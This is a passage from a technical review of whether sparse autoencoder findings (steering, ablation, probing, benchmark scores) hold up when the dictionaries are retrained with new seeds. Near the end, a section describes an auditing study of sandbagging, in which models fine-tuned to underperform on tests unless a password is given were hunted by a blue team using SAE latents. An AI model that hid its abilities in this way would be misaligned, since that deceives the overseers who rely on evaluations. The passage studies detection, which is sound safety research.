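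After the exclusion, the success rates were similar across seeds for Pythia-1.4B but varied more than fivefold for GPT-2. Even so, a few latents could switch the verb with every seed in both models. Delisle and Tan edited latents at a single layer and did not map connections between them, so their experiment tests the selection step of a circuit analysis but not the graph.

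## Steering and editing results rerun with retrained dictionaries

In the subject-verb experiment, Delisle and Tan used each dictionary's own latents and compared the outcomes. Researchers have rarely done this for steering or model editing. In an image classifier, ten dictionaries gave nearly the same result. In a copying task on the language model Gemma-2-2B, three dictionaries gave the same general finding, but the effect size varied almost twofold.

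### Suppressing a class in an image classifier

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained ten SAEs on ResNet-18, an image classifier fine-tuned to sort photographs into ten classes, such as "church" and "golf ball". Just before its final layer, the classifier represents each image as 512 numbers. The final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these numbers, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

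Flovik used the SAEs to edit the final layer's weights:

1. For each class, average every latent's coefficient over the images in that class, and choose the latent with the largest average, ignoring its sign.
2. Take the weight w_ij, which connects entry j of the activation to class i, and shrink it according to the size of c_j, the jth entry of the chosen latent's direction:

   w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

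3. Increase the strength α step by step and record the accuracy on each class.

The last step gives a *suppression curve*. Accuracy on "church" stays high at first and then falls sharply to near zero, while accuracy on the other classes hardly changes.

The ten SAEs had different starting weights and were trained on the data in different orders. Flovik found that they learned different latents but produced nearly identical suppression curves, and that the same classes were hardest to suppress in every run. Flovik shows the similarity of the curves in plots but does not quantify the differences between runs.

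Different latents can give the same curve. Suppose, for example, that three entries of an activation contribute 4, 4 and 2 to an image's church score. The decoder vectors of the two latents below have a cosine similarity of only 0.28, but with α = 1, either edit lowers the score from 10 to 6.

| Entry | Contribution before the edit | Direction of latent A | Contribution after editing with A | Direction of latent B | Contribution after editing with B |
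|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Total | 10 | | 6 | | 6 |

As long as no weight reaches zero, the edit lowers the score for class i by α times

R = Σ |c_j| w_ij x_j

where x_j is the jth entry of the activation. The SAE affects the score only through this one sum. The weights and activations in it belong to the classifier, which stays the same from run to run, and many different directions can give a similar total.

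Accuracy doesn't capture further differences, because it depends only on which class scores highest. The selection step was also fairly easy, since most of the ten classes had one latent that stood out.

The ten dictionaries may have been more alike than they looked. Most SAEs have only nonnegative coefficients, but Flovik's can be negative. Reversing a latent's direction along with its encoder weights therefore changes neither the reconstruction nor the L1 penalty, so each run can produce either sign. Neither the sign nor the numbering of the latents affects the edit. Flovik shows the ten sets of latents side by side but doesn't match them, so we can't tell how much they differ beyond their order and signs. Flovik also cites Paulo and Belrose as evidence that SAE features are stable, although their main finding was that many are not.

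Retraining the classifier had a larger effect. When Flovik fine-tuned ResNet-18 again with other starting weights and settings, different classes became hard to suppress. With batches of 8 to 16 images, a moderate α brought every class close to zero accuracy, but with batches of 64 to 128, some classes were hard to suppress even with strong edits. We would expect this if how hard a class is to suppress depends mainly on the classifier. But the strength of the SAE's L1 penalty also affected how well the edits worked, so agreement across seeds doesn't imply agreement across SAE settings.

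The result may not extend to harder cases. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, latents were more often active for several classes at once (one responded to babies, boys and girls), and edits had more side effects. Flovik doesn't report a seed comparison for that dataset. Suppressing classes by steering gave similar curves, but the ten-seed comparison covers only the weight edits.

### Removing fifty latents from a language model

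An independent researcher reran an ablation experiment on Gemma-2-2B using TopK SAEs trained with three different seeds. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents with k = 100 and was trained on layer 12 activations from 200 million tokens. The model was given 2,000 sequences that contained the adjacent tokens A and B, then A again after a short gap. The correct next token was B, which the model had to copy from earlier in the sequence.

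The researcher ranked latents by how much more active they were on these sequences than on matched controls, then ablated the top-ranked ones. With the first dictionary, the model started at about 58% accuracy.

| Latents ablated together | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 2.6 |
| Top 10 | 4.7 |
| Top 25 | 8.9 |
| Top 50 | 10.1 |
| 50 chosen at random | Less than 1 |

Ablating the top 50 latents lowered accuracy by 18.8 points with the second seed and 12.2 with the third. In every dictionary, the top five included a latent that a language model described as responding to the second occurrence of a recent token.

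The researcher also noted that the latents' index numbers changed between seeds, but the numbering is arbitrary. Without matching the latents' directions, we don't know whether the three sets of 50 contained mostly the same latents.

The claim that the top-ranked latents matter for copying replicated with every seed. All three drops in accuracy are at least ten times as large as the drop from ablating 50 random latents, and they exceed the largest drop from ablating a single attention head, which was about 6.6 points. However, the drops ranged from 10.1 to 18.8 points, so a claim about how much the latents matter did not replicate. If ablating some other set of components lowered accuracy by 15 points, the seed would determine whether the latents appeared more or less important than that set.

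Sampling variation in the test sequences alone is unlikely to explain the spread. With 2,000 sequences, the standard error of the difference between two of these drops should be about 2 points at most, while the largest difference is 8.7 points. The average drop is 13.7 points, but with only three seeds, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 25.

Part of the spread could come from always ablating 50 latents. If one dictionary divides the copying behavior among 40 latents and another among 100, ablating 50 removes most of the behavior with the first dictionary and less with the second. The curve for the first dictionary tested was flattening by 50 latents, but the researcher doesn't give curves for the other two.

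The method of ablation mattered even more for another finding from the same study, which looked for the attention head driving the latent most strongly associated with copying. Setting one head's output to zero lowered the latent's activity by 57%, which looked like clear evidence that the head drove it. But replacing the output with its average raised the latent's activity by 7%. Repeating only the zeroing experiment with new seeds might not have revealed the problem.

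### Stable effects from unstable latents in physics networks?

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) make the stronger claim that ablation effects stay localised in the same way even though retraining produces different latents. They studied small networks trained to solve differential equations, such as the one that describes how heat spreads along a rod. Each network takes a position and a time and outputs the solution at that point. They trained three networks for each of six equations, and three 512-latent SAEs for each network.

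The SAEs had little in common. After one-to-one matching, the average decoder cosine between seeds was 0.33 to 0.37, depending on the equation, and fewer than 2% of latents had a match above 0.7. These averages are not far above chance, since the nearest of 512 random directions in the 128-dimensional activation space typically has a cosine of about 0.26.

Patil and colleagues chose the latent whose activity correlated most strongly with a physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, and ablated it. They measured the ablation's *footprint*, the smallest share of points that contains 80% of the change in the output. The average footprint was 0.32 for SAE latents and 0.59 for principal components, so ablating SAE latents had more localised effects.

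Patil and colleagues argue that the footprint is stable because its standard deviation across physics networks trained with different seeds was below 0.05 for four of the six equations. This doesn't measure the effect of retraining the SAE. In the procedure they list, they compare the decoder directions of all three SAEs but select and ablate latents only from the first. They don't report footprints for the other two.

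The paper cites its main table for the figure of 0.05, but the table gives standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.33. These combine differences between physical quantities with differences between seeds, so they don't prove that the footprint changes with the seed, but they don't support the figure of 0.05 either. For the heat equation, the standard deviation (0.23) is larger than the average footprint (0.165).

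The claim could still be true. The output of these networks is a linear function of the activation, so ablating latent k changes the output at each point by

Δu = z_k · (W_out d_k)

where z_k is the latent's coefficient at that point, d_k is its direction and W_out contains the output weights. The part in brackets is the same at every point. The footprint therefore depends only on where the latent is active and how strongly, while its direction affects only the overall size of the change. Two latents with perpendicular directions have the same footprint if their coefficients are proportional. A low decoder cosine is therefore compatible with a stable footprint, and Patil and colleagues could test the claim by repeating the ablations with the SAEs they have already trained.

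It's also unclear whether the chosen latents are unusually localised. Patil and colleagues compared each with ten other latents of similar average activity, subtracting the others' average footprint from the chosen latent's. By this definition, a negative difference means the chosen latent is more localised. The difference was positive for four of the six equations, and +0.032 on average. They count these positive values as successes in the main text, so either the definition or the interpretation has the wrong sign.

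### Repeating Anthropic's steering work on Llama

In 2024, Anthropic reported that many latents in its model Claude 3 Sonnet had understandable meanings and that amplifying them could steer what the model wrote. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tried to reproduce these findings on Llama 3.1 8B, using a publicly available SAE for each of its 32 layers.

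The basic findings replicated with retrained dictionaries. A latent in layer 18 was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee. Amplifying it made the model write about coffee, and suppressing it removed coffee from a passage about Swedish breakfasts. Latents for sadness, lists and hypothetical statements also steered the model in line with their descriptions.

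Other latents were less predictable. The table gives some of the steering results.

| Description of the latent | Start of the text | Steering strength | What the model wrote about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | "My favorite drink is" | 0 | Margaritas and mojitos |
| | | 2 | Coffee |
| Tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | 0 | Baseball |
| | | 1 | Soccer, then basketball |
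| | | 2 | Tennis, then other sports |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 5 | Coffee |
| | | 6 | Hot tea, then coffee |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | 0 | Hummingbirds |
| | | 2, 5 and 10 | American robins |

Descriptions could also be wrong. A latent in layer 29 described as "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Two latents in other layers had the same description but responded to different words and steered the model differently. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic text in early layers, and had little effect in late ones.

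Ronge and colleagues changed the language model along with the dictionary, so their results don't show the effect of changing only the seed. They assumed that different models learn similar features, so they treated results from Llama as evidence about Claude. If a latent steers badly in Llama, the cause could be the model, the layer, the SAE's training or the automatic description.

The replicated claim, that some latents are interpretable and can steer the model, is also fairly weak. A few good examples among the roughly one million latents in the 32 dictionaries are enough to support it. Replicating it gives little evidence about whether a particular latent would reappear after retraining, or how many latents steer reliably.

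The failures are also hard to interpret because Ronge and colleagues generated text with some randomness but kept the evaluation seed fixed. Without repeated samples, we can't tell whether the tennis latent usually produces text about soccer at a strength of 1 or did so by chance. They chose their examples to show that problems are easy to find, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problems are.

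### Steering experiments that change only the SAE's seed

Six arXiv searches found no steering experiments on language models that vary only the SAE's training seed. The searches did not cover forum posts. The closest experiment is Delisle and Tan's, but they copied coefficients between sentences instead of adding a direction.

Among steering studies, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* comes closest to rerunning steering results with retrained dictionaries. It tested whether penalising large weights makes SAEs more reproducible. In TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of latents in use that recurred across three seeds from less than 2% to about 35%. However, the steering experiments used only one SAE with the penalty and one without.

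The penalty appeared to double the success rate. A language model judged whether the steered text had moved towards the concept in each latent's description. By this measure, 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) succeeded without the penalty and 72 of 555 (13.0%) succeeded with it. The difference is statistically significant if the attempts are independent, but the calculation doesn't include variation between training runs, so another pair of SAEs might have shown a larger or smaller difference.

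The comparison also leaves out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the SAE with the penalty because they had no valid description. If steering had failed with every one of them, the success rate would have been 72 in 900, or 8%.

Larger steering studies also did not repeat their results with retrained SAEs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared steering with 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five SAE types and six sparsity levels. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) used existing SAEs to study which latents can steer a model without unwanted effects.

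Some studies vary a seed but keep the SAEs fixed. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repeated a knowledge-removal procedure with three seeds, and Saadatinia and colleagues resampled the prompts for their steering vectors.

Other papers retrain the SAE but don't intervene on the model. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) trained SAEs with five seeds on models that control robots, and found latents with similar patterns of activity over time in every run. But it showed only the five most stable latents, which were bound to look more consistent than typical ones.

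*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) studied language models after removing some of their weights. At most 3.9% of latents had a close counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed. In Gemma 3, this share fell from 2.7% in the full model to 2.1% after one pruning method removed 60% of the weights, and the trend was consistent across pairs of seeds. As in Flovik's experiment, the general pattern was far more reproducible than the individual latents, but this doesn't show whether steering results would be too.

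### What reruns and paired tests can each show

A rerun tests both the choice of latents and their effects, while a paired test, such as Li's output test, covers only the effects. A paired test can also be too strict for a claim about the model. In the church example, the two latents match poorly in direction, but either one supports the same conclusion about the class.

A rerun can give the same outcome for reasons that have little to do with what the SAE has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether an edit can change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others. SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values scored 0.57 to 0.62. A version that only partly froze the directions scored 0.78, matching or beating fully trained SAEs.

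If random directions can support edits this well, similar scores across seeds are weak evidence that any of the SAEs learned the model's own features. No pair passed Li's paired test with random directions, so that test was much harder to pass by accident. The two studies used different models and kinds of intervention, but the contrast suggests that paired tests better show whether a specific learned latent carries over between seeds.

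Paired tests can also help explain why reruns disagree. In the Gemma experiment, ablating the top 50 latents had a larger effect with one seed than with the others. Finding each latent's counterpart in the other dictionaries and ablating it separately would show whether the same latents had larger effects with that seed or the ranking had selected different latents.

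## Probing accuracy and benchmark scores across seeds

Reconstruction error and probing accuracy averaged over many tasks stay largely the same across seeds, even though the latents change. Scores based on a few datasets are less stable and can differ more between two seeds than between two versions of a training method. Matching scores are also weak evidence about the latents, because SAEs with partly random weights can score about as well as trained ones.

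Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, gave an early example of different latents serving the same function. They trained end-to-end SAEs to preserve GPT-2's output when the reconstruction replaced the original activations, but not to match those activations. Two seeds produced quite different latents, so Braun and colleagues suggested that many sets of latents can lead to the same output. Latents were similar across both seeds in standard SAEs, which were trained to reconstruct the activations, and in end-to-end SAEs that were also trained to keep later layers' activations close to the originals. The standard SAEs were ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, a type that later studies also found to be relatively reproducible.

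### Probing accuracy after retraining

In sparse probing, a researcher picks the k latents that best distinguish examples of a concept from other examples and trains a classifier only on those latents. *Beyond SAEs* reports this test for seven types of dictionary, each trained with three seeds that set both the starting weights and the order of the data.

For GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, the score was the average AUROC over 113 yes-or-no tasks. AUROC is the chance that a classifier rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. The standard deviation across seeds rounded to 0.00 in all 28 cases, which covered every type of dictionary in both models, with one latent and with five. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the consistency of these results leaves little doubt that it is small.

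In the vision model CLIP, this stability depends little on the latents. The table compares five of the dictionary types, each with 12,288 latents. A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct activations using only its first n latents, for several values of n. ConSDL, the study's proposed method, has no encoder and instead optimises the coefficients for each activation. The probing score here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 1.

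| Dictionary | Average decoder cosine of matched latents | Probing score with one latent | Probing score with five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.53 | 0.48 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.00 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.46 ± 0.01 | 0.53 ± 0.00 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.45 ± 0.00 | 0.52 ± 0.00 |
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 0.46 ± 0.00 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.52 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.00 |

Matched latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.27 in the Matryoshka dictionaries and 0.78 in the ConSDL dictionaries. Probing scores varied equally little across seeds for both, so this difference could not be detected from the scores alone.

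Averaging over many tasks explains part of the stability. Suppose a new seed changes the score on each of the 113 language tasks independently, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.05/√113, or 0.0047, which rounds to 0.00. The published figures are therefore compatible with changes of several points on individual tasks. A claim that one latent detects French corresponds to a single task, so a stable average doesn't show that the claim would hold with a new seed.

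Delisle and Tan trained probes on four text classification tasks, using SAEs with five seeds for each of eight language models. They report the average accuracy over seeds but not the spread, so their results can't show directly how much the seed matters. Averaging over tasks also hides changes in accuracy. With 20 latents, switching from standard SAEs to SAEs trained without the dominant direction PC1 changed the accuracy averaged over tasks by less than one percentage point in every model, but the change on individual tasks ranged from −2.4 to +3.1 points.

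### Noise from the test itself

Before we attribute a difference between two scores to training, we need to know how much the test varies when the SAE stays the same. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this for SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks. It includes:

- *Sparse probing*, in a default version with five datasets and a newer version, sae-probes, with 113.
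- *Automated interpretability*, which scores written explanations of latents much as Paulo and Belrose did.
- *RAVEL*, the fact-editing benchmark described earlier.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR), which starts with a classifier trained on data where two properties always occur together, such as profession and gender. The test ablates the latents most associated with the unwanted property and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.
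- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP), which ablates the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures whether this harms that classifier more than the others.

Chanin ran each test with five evaluation seeds on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. The *coefficient of variation* in the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

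| Benchmark | Mean score | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
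| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before we can be 95% confident that the gap isn't just noise from the test. If one run has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of s√2. Because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, the calculation uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose cutoff is 2.78:

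minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Suppose two SAEs score 0.722 and 0.750 on sparse probing with one latent. The minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.009, or 0.035, so the gap of 0.028 could easily be noise. Testing each SAE with three evaluation seeds and comparing the averages lowers the requirement to about 2.27s, or 0.020, and the same gap would then count as reliable. (Chanin gives multipliers of roughly 1.6 for three seeds and 1.0 for five, but the formula in the same appendix gives 2.3 and 1.5.)

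The threshold is only a guide for other SAEs, since the standard deviation varied up to about twofold across the four that Chanin tested. More importantly, the threshold is for comparing two particular sets of saved weights. Repeating the test can show that one dictionary scores higher than another, but not whether it would still score higher after both were retrained.

### Noise from the training seed

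Chanin examined the effect of retraining by training twelve Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with three seeds for each of four variants. The variants differed only in how many partial dictionaries the SAE had to reconstruct activations with at each training step. Chanin scored nine snapshots of each SAE, taken during training.

This design divides the variance of each score into three parts: differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between snapshots of the same SAE. The table gives each part as a percentage of the sum of the three.

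| Score | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39 | 0 | 61 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27 | 8 | 65 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 25 | 9 | 66 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 25 | 26 | 49 |
| TPP, ten latents | 10 | 13 | 77 |
| SCR, ten latents | 9 | 45 | 46 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 9 | 64 | 26 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 5 | 71 | 24 |

The training seed contributed almost nothing to the variance in reconstruction error, which supports the common claim that aggregate scores are stable across seeds. Default sparse probing scores don't support it, because with one latent, the seed accounted for 71% of the variance and the SAE variant for only 5%.

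Random noise in the test is unlikely to explain that 71%. If every score were independent noise, averaging over nine snapshots would remove most of it, and the seed's share would be about 10% at most. So the three seeds must have produced dictionaries with lasting differences in score, although some of these might disappear with other test examples.

These shares don't measure the size of the differences in accuracy points. The four variants were very similar, so even a small effect of the seed could outweigh the effect of the variant. The results are therefore compatible with the tiny standard deviations in *Beyond SAEs*. Variation between seeds that hardly matters when describing one dictionary can still change which of two similar training methods looks better.

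In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. The share exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 scores that Chanin examined: four measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations and uses its latents, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

For nine of the 34 scores, including sparse probing with one latent and SCR with ten, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds. A researcher who had trained one SAE per variant would have recommended whichever variant scored best with that seed. Chanin notes that nine is no more than we would expect from chance. If the best variant were random for each seed, about 13 of the 34 scores would have three different winners and about two would have the same winner every time. Nine other scores had the same winner with all three seeds, so some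 scores do detect real differences between variants.

However, agreement across seeds doesn't make a score valid. TPP with 500 latents was highest for the same variant with every seed, but this score fell as training continued, and that variant's score had fallen least.

### Why the number of latents matters

A probe's accuracy should depend less on the seed when the probe can use many latents than when it is limited to one. Suppose half of 200 texts are in French. In the dictionary from one seed, a single latent is active on exactly the 100 French texts. In the dictionary from another seed, two latents are each active on a different 50 of them. A probe limited to one latent classifies all 200 texts correctly with the first dictionary but only 150 (75%) with the second. A probe that uses two latents can reach 100% with either.

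As the number of latents grows, the probe's accuracy also approaches that of a classifier trained directly on the model's activations. That classifier doesn't use an SAE, so the SAE's seed can't affect it. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, the standard SAEs came steadily closer to that classifier's accuracy.

| Latents available to the probe | Average accuracy across the eight models (%) | Shortfall from a probe on the full activations (percentage points) |
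|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 to 63 | 21 to 28 |
| 20 | 74 to 81 | 5 to 7 |
| 100 | 78 to 84 | 1 to 4 |

The evidence on seeds mostly fits this account. The vision results in *Beyond SAEs* cover seven dictionary types on each of two models. The standard deviation across seeds was at least 0.01 in seven of these 14 cases with one latent, but in only one with five latents. In the language results, the standard deviations round to zero with either number of latents, so we can't tell whether the spread shrinks.

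Delisle and Tan's comparison of standard SAEs with SAEs trained without PC1 suggests the same thing. In a typical model, the choice between them changed average accuracy by 1.2 points with one latent and by 0.4 points with either 20 or 100. The comparison varied the training data, so it is only indirect evidence about seeds.

Chanin's results are less clear. In default sparse probing, the seed's share of the variance fell from 71% with one latent to 45% with ten. With sae-probes, it was 8% with one latent, 34% with two, 9% with five and 21% with 16. The total variance also changes with the number of latents, and three seeds give only rough estimates, so these results neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

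The number of tasks may matter more than the number of latents. With one latent and a fixed SAE, the standard deviation across evaluation seeds was 0.009 for the default version and 0.001 for sae-probes. If tasks vary independently, going from five tasks to 113 reduces the standard deviation of the average by a factor of about 4.8. The rest of the reduction could come from sae-probes tuning its classifiers' settings by cross-validation.

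### When the dictionary chooses where to measure

Scores for individual latents can also differ between dictionaries because researchers measure the latents at different places in the text. To score a latent by ablation, they usually remove it at the token where it is most active. Two latents from different dictionaries may be most active in different parts of the text even if they have nearly the same direction.

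Valentin Noël measured the consequences in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, using six TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and six for Gemma 3 1B. The SAEs for each model had the same starting weights, so that a latent's index would mean the same thing in all six. One was a baseline, and each of the other five changed one thing: the learning rate, k, the data order, or how far the latents' directions could move from their starting values (two SAEs, with different limits).

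Noël ablated each latent at up to six tokens and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Some of the variation in these effects comes from differences between latents, and some from one SAE producing larger effects than another overall. A researcher would interpret the interaction between latent and SAE as a difference between SAEs in the effect of a particular latent. Noël estimated this interaction twice for the same latents, once with tokens selected separately for each SAE and once with the same tokens for all six SAEs.

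| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction, as a share of the variance: each SAE's own tokens | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| Interaction, as a share of the variance: shared tokens | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Reliability: each SAE's own tokens | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Reliability: shared tokens | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Reliability here is the expected squared correlation between latents' scores from one set of SAEs and their scores from another. Reliability rises because the interaction shrinks, so the last two rows are not separate evidence.

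Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from measuring at different tokens. Any two SAEs had the same most active token for only 13.9% of latents in Gemma 2 and 11.3% in Gemma 3. For Gemma 3, the size of the improvement depends partly on how the researcher chooses the shared tokens, because another reasonable rule left an interaction of 6.3%. The comparison also covers only latents active in all six SAEs at common tokens, which were 55% of those evaluated in Gemma 2 and 35% in Gemma 3.

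Noël argues that SAEs with the same starting weights are the most similar dictionaries anyone would compare, so disagreement across seeds should be at least this large. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure disagreement between SAEs with different starting weights, which would require matching their latents first. Li's experiment with reordered data suggests that even shared starting weights may not keep the indices aligned. However, the small interaction at shared tokens suggests that they mostly stayed aligned for the latents in the comparison.

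Noël also compared six Gemma Scope dictionaries, which differ in width and sparsity and don't share starting weights. When latents from two dictionaries were matched by decoder cosine, both latents in a pair activated most strongly on the same token in only 30% to 48% of pairs, depending on the dictionaries. In the two comparisons Noël examined more closely, the share was still 60% and 52% among pairs with a cosine above 0.9.

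A study that compares ablation effects across seeds could therefore find a difference that comes only from the choice of token. Yeung's GPT-2 experiment avoided this problem by ablating both latents of a pair at the tokens where the first was most active.

### What equal scores can prove

Two dictionaries can get the same score because they learned the same features or because the test doesn't detect their differences. Chanin examined the second possibility with artificial activations made from known features. Nearly all of the 35 SAEs scored above 0.99 when a probe used 16 latents to detect one of the features the SAEs had room to learn. Yet the average cosine between their latents and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the score barely distinguished SAEs that had recovered the features to quite different degrees.

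Probing accuracy tracked feature recovery better on harder tasks, which combined two or three features. With 16 latents, its rank correlation with the average cosine was 0.87 when the tasks combined only features the SAEs had room to learn. SCR was much less reliable. With ten latents, an artificial SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and with 500 latents, SAEs that had recovered the features better tended to score worse. Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP.

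Chanin also deliberately damaged a real SAE from Gemma Scope with about 16,000 latents. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the latents. Another had entirely random weights, with a threshold that kept the number of active latents the same.

| Benchmark | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
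| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the directions had no detectable effect on probing or automated interpretability scores, because those tests use only the latents' activity. Equal probing scores therefore can't show that two dictionaries contain the same directions, which are what most studies of seed dependence compare. Scores on RAVEL, SCR and TPP collapsed, because those tests remove or edit latents and so depend on their directions.

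The SAE with random weights scored clearly below the original on every benchmark. This seems to conflict with *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, in which random baselines matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. The results differ because those baselines are only partly random. For example, one type keeps its random starting directions but still trains its encoder.

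A trained encoder can learn to activate latents on recognisable inputs whatever their decoder directions are, which is enough for probing and automated interpretability. It can also learn to activate each latent where its fixed direction helps the reconstruction. After the directions of a finished SAE are shuffled, its latents no longer activate where their directions help, which may be why Chanin's shuffled SAE failed RAVEL while SAEs trained with fixed random directions did much better.

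If two seeds both give a probing score of 0.86, we can conclude that neither encoder is random and that both put the information needed for these tasks into a few latents. This supports claims about the model, such as that its activations distinguish French from English, but a probe on the activations could have shown that without an SAE. To claim that a particular latent represents French and will return after retraining, a researcher has to test that latent, for example with Li's paired ablations. No pair with random decoder directions passed that test.

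## Audits and catalogues of behaviour made with a single dictionary

Auditors use SAEs to look for signs of behaviour that developers would want to know about, such as a model hiding its abilities. Other researchers use them to catalogue what a model represents. Both uses depend on which latents the dictionary contains, so stable benchmark scores are little evidence that the results would survive retraining with a different seed.

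Two recent audits each relied on SAEs trained with a single seed. Another team used an SAE to catalogue reasoning steps. They retrained it five times and got nearly the same latents each time, but it had only 15 latents.

### Searching for a model that hides its abilities

A model is *sandbagging* if it performs below its true ability on a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied whether auditors could detect this. A red team fine-tuned five language models. Two of them did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and a blue team had to work out which two. Anthropic's earlier audit of a model with a hidden objective inspired the game, but here the red team could also make harmless models look suspicious. The blue team at first classified only one of the five models correctly. Once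 it could train the models, it classified two correctly.

The blue team did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. Taylor and colleagues tried them after the game, when they already knew that the two sandbagging models were Cedar and Oak. The red team had made both from Llama 3.3 70B, so Taylor and colleagues could use a public SAE with 65,536 latents that the interpretability company Goodfire had trained on layer 50 of that model.

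They ranked the latents by how often each was among the ten most active in a sample, and again by average strength. The two rankings were similar. For Cedar and Oak, some of the top latents had descriptions about programming errors, hedging and refusal. For the original Llama, more of the top latents concerned the task itself, such as step-by-step mathematics.

This pattern looks like evidence of sandbagging, but other results weaken it:

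- On the tests, the original Llama's most active latent had the description "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request". The tests contained no explicit refusals, so an auditor could have accused a harmless model.
- Latent 17006, described as the assistant acknowledging that it may be wrong, was more active in Cedar on the tests than on ordinary instructions. But it was not among the top latents, and its activity only weakly tracked the amount of sandbagging.
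- In Oak, the same latent was about equally active with and without the password.

Taylor and colleagues remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped the blue team.

They checked their setup by comparing the most active latents with those returned by Goodfire's service, and found an overlap of 50% to 80% on single conversations. The service presumably runs the same SAE, so lists of top latents can differ noticeably even without a new seed. They also read examples to see whether the latents' descriptions fitted. They did not repeat the analysis with a second dictionary, and they left ablating or steering with the suspicious latents to future work.

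We therefore don't know which parts of the result depend on the seed. Another SAE might have no counterpart to latent 17006 but still give lists full of errors and hedging. Replicating that broader pattern would be more useful to an auditor than finding the same latent again.

### Bringing back erased concepts in image generators

*Concept erasure* edits an image generator so that it no longer draws a particular concept, such as nudity or a copyrighted character. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used SAEs to test whether an edited model could still be made to draw the erased concept. They applied each of six erasure methods to 13 concepts, and 67 of the 78 combinations suppressed the concept well enough to test.

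For each combination, the audit worked as follows:

1. Run the original and edited models on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on a busy pavement.
2. Choose the three places in the network where the original model responds most to the concept, and train a TopK SAE on the original model's activations at each.
3. At each place, select the ten latents that best combine a consistent response to the concept in the original model with a weakened response in the edited one.
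4. Add these latents' directions to the edited model's activations while it draws new scenes, weighting each by its average response in the original model.
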